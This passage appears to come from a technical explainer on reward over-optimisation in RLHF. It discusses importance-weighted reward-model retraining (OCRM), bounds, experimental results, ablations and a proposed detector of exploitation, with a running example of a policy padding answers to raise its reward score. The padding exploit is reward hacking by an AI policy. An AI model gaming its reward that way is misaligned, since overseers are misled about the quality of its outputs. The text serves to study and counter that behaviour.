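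The weights are also no longer bounded by $N$. *High-Confidence Off-Policy (or Counterfactual) Variance Estimation* (2021) points out that even if the logging policy gives every action a probability above 0.1, the weight of a ten-step sequence can be on the order of $10^{10}$. A language model's response has hundreds of steps, and many of its tokens have probabilities well below 0.1. For policies that move as far as those of Wang and colleagues, a valid bound computed from the old labels would almost always be undetermined.

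The three verdicts, the simultaneous bounds and the fallback still apply to checkpoints from reinforcement learning if the developer can get a reliable estimate and standard error for each checkpoint. BoN-DR can also evaluate Best-of-N sampling from a model already trained with reinforcement learning, using labels on that model's own responses. This would measure what the extra selection adds, but not whether the training improved the model.

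A developer could also run the Best-of-N check on the old policy before training. If picking the response that the reward model scores highest out of 16 lowers the true value, the reward model has a fault that training may also exploit. A good result is less informative, because reinforcement learning can move the policy much further and produce responses that no practical number of samples from the old policy would include.

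## Retraining the reward model with importance weights

Off-policy evaluation uses old labels to measure how badly a reward model misjudges the new policy. A developer can also use the same labels and importance weights to train a new reward model that is more accurate on the new policy's responses, and then continue training the policy against it. Ackermann and colleagues call this Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling (OCRM). OCRM doesn't measure whether the policy has improved, because the retrained model's scores may also be wrong. Checking for improvement still requires labels held out from retraining.

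### Why the best reward model depends on the policy

Ackermann et al. describe over-optimisation as covariate shift under a misspecified model, a problem they take from Shimodaira (2000). Covariate shift means that the inputs change while the rule linking inputs to labels stays the same. Here, the policy starts producing different responses, but people would judge any given response as before. A model is misspecified if no setting of its parameters reproduces the true reward. Such a model can't fit every response, so its best parameters depend on which responses are common.

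Suppose the plain, good and padded answers in the original three-answer example are one, two and three paragraphs long. The reward model can only multiply the length by a number $\theta$, and annotators always choose the better answer. When two of the old policy's answers differ in length, the longer one wins 79% of the time, mostly because good answers beat plain ones. The best fit is $\theta \approx +0.60$, which rewards length. The new policy pads 60% of its answers, so when two of its answers differ in length, the longer one wins only 11% of the time, and the best fit is $\theta \approx -1.90$. Collecting more comparisons from the old policy would not help, because even an unlimited number would give +0.60.

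If the reward model could give each kind of answer its own score, it would learn the correct order from either policy's comparisons. With unlimited data, weighting therefore helps only if the model is misspecified. Ackermann's team assume that reward models generally are, because human preferences are too complex to reproduce exactly.

With $\theta = -1.90$, the corrected model in the example also wrongly ranks plain answers above good ones. A policy optimised fully against it would write only plain answers, whose value of 0.50 is below the old policy's 0.56. The correction is useful only near the policy for which the developer computed the weights.

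### Weighting each comparison

To estimate what the usual training loss would be on comparisons of the new policy's responses, OCRM multiplies the loss on each old comparison by two importance weights:

$$\mathcal{L}_\pi(r) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\Big[w(x,y_w)\,w(x,y_l)\,\big(-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))\big)\Big].$$

The weights do not depend on the annotators' behaviour, because it is the same for both policies and cancels. Retraining requires a weight for each response, whereas the win-rate estimate weights one response at a time because the other still represents the old policy.

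Multiplying the weights of the two responses in a pair makes the effect of poor overlap much worse. If the two responses are independent, the mean squared weight of a pair is the square of that for a single response. In the three-answer example, 7.57 becomes about 57, and the effective sample size falls from 13% of the log to 1.7%, or about 17 comparisons out of 1,000. With many prompts the loss is at least as large, since an average of squares is never below the square of the average. The heaviest pairs can also be the least useful. Two padded answers have a combined weight of $12 \times 12 = 144$, but comparing them gives the reward model no information about whether padding is bad.

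The paper's theorem has a similar dependence on the weights. Let $W$ be the largest possible weight of a pair, $C$ the largest possible loss on one comparison and $N$ the number of comparisons. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the model $\tilde r$ trained on the weighted comparisons satisfies

$$\mathcal{L}_\pi(\tilde r) - \mathcal{L}_\pi(r^*) \;\le\; 4W\,\mathfrak{R}_N(\mathcal{F}) + W C\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{N}},$$

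where $r^*$ is the best reward model in the family for the new policy. The Rademacher complexity $\mathfrak{R}_N(\mathcal{F})$ measures how well this family could fit random labels on $N$ comparisons, and it shrinks as $N$ grows if the parameters are bounded. The proof is the standard one for unweighted training, except that multiplying each loss by up to $W$ multiplies both terms by $W$.

The number of comparisons has to grow in proportion to $W^2$ to keep the second term constant. If scores lie between 0 and 1, $C$ is about 1.31. Reducing the second term to 0.1 at 95% confidence then takes about 1,300 comparisons without weights and 26 million when $W = 144$. The bound is a worst case, so far fewer comparisons may be enough. But for long responses, $W$ can be so large that the bound is useless at any practical sample size.

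The theorem compares the retrained model with the best model in its family, which may still be wrong about the true reward. The paper acknowledges that the theorem also does not guarantee a good policy. The paper also derives an upper limit on how much worse the unweighted model can be, and notes that this limit may not shrink to zero even with unlimited data. This does not prove that weighting helps, because the actual difference can be zero even when the limit is not.

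### Retraining in stages

Ideally, the developer would retrain the reward model after every policy update, but this would take too much computation. OCRM retrains it only occasionally:

1. The starting policy writes two responses to each prompt, a trusted judge picks the better one, and the developer trains a first reward model with equal weights.
2. The policy trains against this reward model for $k$ samples, usually 100,000.
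3. The developer computes the probability of every logged response under the current policy and the starting policy, and retrains the reward model on the same comparisons with the resulting weights.
4. The current policy replaces the starting policy as the reference for the KL penalty, since the new reward model should be most accurate near the current policy.
5. Training continues for another $k$ samples, and the cycle repeats until there have been $m$ stages of policy training.

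Retraining the reward model does not require labelling new responses. Training in three stages took 653 minutes on eight A100 GPUs, compared with 549 minutes for ordinary training. Each retraining took 52 minutes, including 10 to compute the weights.

The language-model experiments did not use the weights in the theorem. To reduce the variance, they replaced each pair's weight $w$ with

$$\left(\frac{w}{\alpha + (1-\alpha)\,w}\right)^{\eta}, \qquad \alpha = 0.9,\quad \eta = 0.001.$$

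The fraction is at most 10, and $10^{0.001}$ is about 1.002. So a pair that is $e^{100}$ times as likely under the new policy counts only 0.2% more than a pair equally likely under both, and one that is $e^{100}$ times less likely counts about 10% less. In the length example, all the weights would be within half a percent of 1, and $\theta$ would stay at about +0.60.

Ackermann and colleagues suggest that this exponent roughly gives the geometric mean of the token ratios for responses of 106 tokens. That would require an exponent of 1/106, or 0.0094, for a single response, so the weights they used were much flatter than the geometric mean. Flattening makes the method stable, but it also removes most of the correction the theorem describes.

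### Results on summaries and chatbot answers

A small experiment did use the full weights. The policy chose points on a plane with a wavy reward surface, and the reward model had only four hidden units, so it could not fit the whole surface. As the policy moved, the first reward model became inaccurate and the true reward started to fall. Retraining after every 200,000 samples made the reward model accurate near the current policy, and the policy came close to the best possible reward in three stages. The experiment closely matches the theory because the reward model is misspecified and there is enough overlap for the weights to work.

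The main experiments used the gold-reward-model design, with an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model as the judge. The two tasks were summarising Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset and answering short requests from AlpacaFarm, a chatbot dataset. The starting policies produced 278,496 pairs of responses for the gold model to label.

The comparison included several other methods:

- Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, used here with one fixed reward model. The largest model used a related algorithm, GRPO.
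- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Weighted preference optimisation (WPO) also multiplies each comparison by the current policy's probability of the two responses.
- RLP-SPG retrains the reward model on the new policy's responses with artificial labels. It groups ten responses to a prompt by meaning and treats one from the largest group as preferred.

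The table shows how often the gold model preferred each policy's response to the reference response in the dataset, in percent.

| Method | Summaries, Pythia 1B | Summaries, Qwen 1.5B | Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | Chatbot, Pythia 1B | Chatbot, Qwen 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 17.8 | 31.6 | 28.1 | 27.5 | 12.5 | 39.3 |
| DPO | 43.7 | 76.1 | 64.8 | 70.3 | 12.4 | 67.6 |
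| WPO | 47.0 | 77.1 | 64.5 | 71.5 | 10.9 | 64.5 |
| PPO or GRPO | 62.9 | 80.5 | 47.3 | 64.9 | 21.3 | 66.1 |
| RLP-SPG | 57.1 | 72.8 | – | – | 23.6 | 60.8 |
| OCRM, two stages | 71.4 | 87.7 | 63.4 | 78.6 | 25.3 | 68.5 |
| OCRM, three stages | 73.6 | 89.6 | 75.4 | 79.8 | 24.5 | 69.5 |

Three-stage OCRM beat every other method in all six settings. In the first column, which averages three runs, it led PPO by 10.7 points, with a standard deviation between runs of 1.7 points for OCRM and 2.7 for PPO. The other columns come from single runs, so the leads of 3 to 4 points over PPO on the chatbot task are less certain. Two-stage OCRM used only 200,000 training samples on the summarisation task, against 300,000 for PPO, so longer training does not explain its advantage.

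The improvement did not depend on the Skywork judge. When GPT-4.1 nano supplied both the training labels and the final judgements, the win rate was 57.0% for PPO and 70.4% for three-stage OCRM. In a separate run, adding a fifth stage raised the win rate only from 74.4% to 74.9%. The method also helped when there were fewer comparisons, although DPO and WPO outperformed it when data were scarce.

### How much the weights contribute

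OCRM changes the reward model, but it also moves the reference for the KL penalty and resets PPO's value function, which predicts future reward. The paper tested the last two changes separately in single runs with the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model:

| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with a reset value function | 60.0% |
| PPO with a moved KL reference | 67.5% |
| OCRM, two stages | 68.6% |
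| OCRM, three stages | 71.7% |

Moving the KL reference alone achieved 7.9 of the 9.0 points that two-stage OCRM gained over PPO. The remaining 1.1 points are smaller than the typical variation between runs. The third stage gained another 3.1 points, but this gain may not come from the importance weights either. A reward model retrained on the same data probably makes somewhat different errors, so switching to it could stop the policy from exploiting one model's peculiarities for too long. The paper does not report a run that retrains the reward model with equal weights, which would be needed to separate this effect from that of the importance weights.

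Changing the strength of the weights made no clear difference. With $\alpha = 1$ and exponents of 0.001, 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03, the win rates were 74.3%, 70.0%, 74.3% and 72.2%, compared with 64.4% for PPO. A pair weight of $e^{100}$ becomes about 1.1 with an exponent of 0.001 and about 20 with an exponent of 0.03. If the weights caused most of the improvement, such a large change should probably have had a visible effect, though a small effect could go unnoticed in single runs.

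*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026), a later paper with the same first author, moved the reference instead of reweighting. The win rate on summaries rose from 62.2% to 78.1% for the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model and from 68.5% to 76.4% for the 2.8-billion-parameter one, but fell slightly for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, from 82.5% to 82.0%. These figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones because the paper used GRPO instead of PPO, but they show that moving the reference can produce large gains without importance weights.

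Moving the reference lets the policy get further from its starting point. In theory, the best policy after $i$ such moves is the same as under a single penalty that is $i$ times weaker. In both papers, however, weakening the penalty did not match the results of moving the reference. The 2026 paper attributes this to long training between moves, which brings the policy to flatter regions, where small changes to its parameters hardly alter the score and reward models tend to be more accurate. In one training run, a fixed reward model's loss on the current policy's responses did fall as the policy settled. The paper warns that the reward model can also be wrong in a flat region.

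Weighting also might not help a large reward model much. A network that can rank every logged comparison correctly can bring every loss close to zero, whatever the positive weights. The weights then mainly affect which comparisons it fits first, unless training stops early or a penalty keeps the parameters small. If the reward model is wrong because its training data contain too few examples of a behaviour, weighting makes those examples count more but does not add any.

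Some exploits may be missing from the log altogether. Ackermann et al. point out that the softmax keeps the weights defined, but the log without padded answers contains no comparison that involves padding, so no choice of weights can train the reward model to penalise it.

### Disagreement as a possible detector

If retraining with weights does correct the reward model, the difference between the original model $r$ and the corrected model $\tilde r$ might reveal exploitation. The developer would have both models score fresh responses from the old and new policies and compute

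$$\hat G = \big[S_r(\pi)-S_r(\pi_0)\big] - \big[S_{\tilde r}(\pi)-S_{\tilde r}(\pi_0)\big].$$

The disagreement between the original and corrected models' score gains equals the exploitation gap if the corrected model's gain equals the true gain and all quantities have the same unit. In the length example, the average answer grows from 1.35 to 2.5 paragraphs. The original model's average score rises by 0.69 while the fully corrected model's falls by 2.19, so the disagreement correctly suggests that the policy has become worse. The size of the fall means little, because error-free comparisons do not determine the unit of reward.

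The detector would work only if the weights changed the reward model by correcting the errors that the policy exploits. With the flattened weights used in the language-model experiments, the two models in the length example would be nearly identical, and the exploitation would go unnoticed. With full weights, a handful of comparisons could determine the corrected model, so the models might disagree because of noise. If the log contained no padded answers, both models would learn only that longer answers win and would reward padding.

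The two models also share their labels and pretrained network, so they may make the same errors. Two reward models trained on the same data can still differ on unfamiliar responses, so a developer would need to retrain at least one more model with equal weights and check whether the weighted model disagrees with the original more than the equal-weight model does.

Ackermann and colleagues do not test such a detector, and they report the reward model's accuracy on the new policy's responses only for the small experiment. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) also describes a related idea, a penalty for disagreement within an ensemble. The penalty's success would not validate the detector, because the disagreement comes from differences between ensemble members, not from a correction for the new policy. The gold-reward-model design would allow a direct test of whether $\hat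 G$ follows the measured gap from one checkpoint to the next.

### Related corrections

Methods that train the policy directly on comparisons can use the same pair weights. DPO treats $\beta \log w(x,y)$ as the score of a response, so the policy replaces the reward model. In *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) multiply each comparison's DPO loss by the product of its two weights, with a cap, to keep DPO's built-in penalty effective as the policy moves away from the starting policy.

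They tested this on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. On summaries with a weak penalty, ordinary DPO peaked early and then got worse, while the weighted version stopped moving at about 30 nats and did not decline. On a dialogue dataset, GPT-4 preferred the weighted version's responses to the reference responses 74.0% of the time, compared with 71.1% for DPO.

Nguyen's team explain the result as a form of early stopping. As training progressed, the average weight of the logged responses fell, so the comparisons influenced the policy less and less. As in the log without padded answers, a low average weight suggests that the new policy writes responses missing from the log. The weights therefore seem to help by slowing training when the log no longer covers the policy's responses. This is safer than extrapolating, but it does not correct any errors about the missing responses.

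Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, train a reward model without importance weights, using labelled responses from a source domain and unlabelled responses from a target domain. One part of the network learns the source domain's preferences. Another, the critic, estimates the Wasserstein distance between the two domains' internal representations, which is the least total movement needed to turn one set into the other. The network learns representations that make this distance small. The theory bounds the target error by the source error plus $\tfrac12 K W_1$, where $W_1$ is the distance and $K$ limits how quickly the reward model's score can change.

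When transferring preferences from English to Korean, Thai and Chinese, the method raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 66.1%. From clean to noisy text, it raised accuracy from 67.1% to 70.3%. Unlike importance weighting, it does not need overlap or response probabilities, so a developer could in principle use the old policy's labelled responses as the source and the new policy's unlabelled ones as the target.

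None of the paper's four applications involves a policy trained against the reward model, and that case could be much harder. If padding is the main difference between the old and new responses, the network can make the two sets look alike by ignoring padding. The distance would then be small, but the reward model would lose the information it needs to penalise padded answers.
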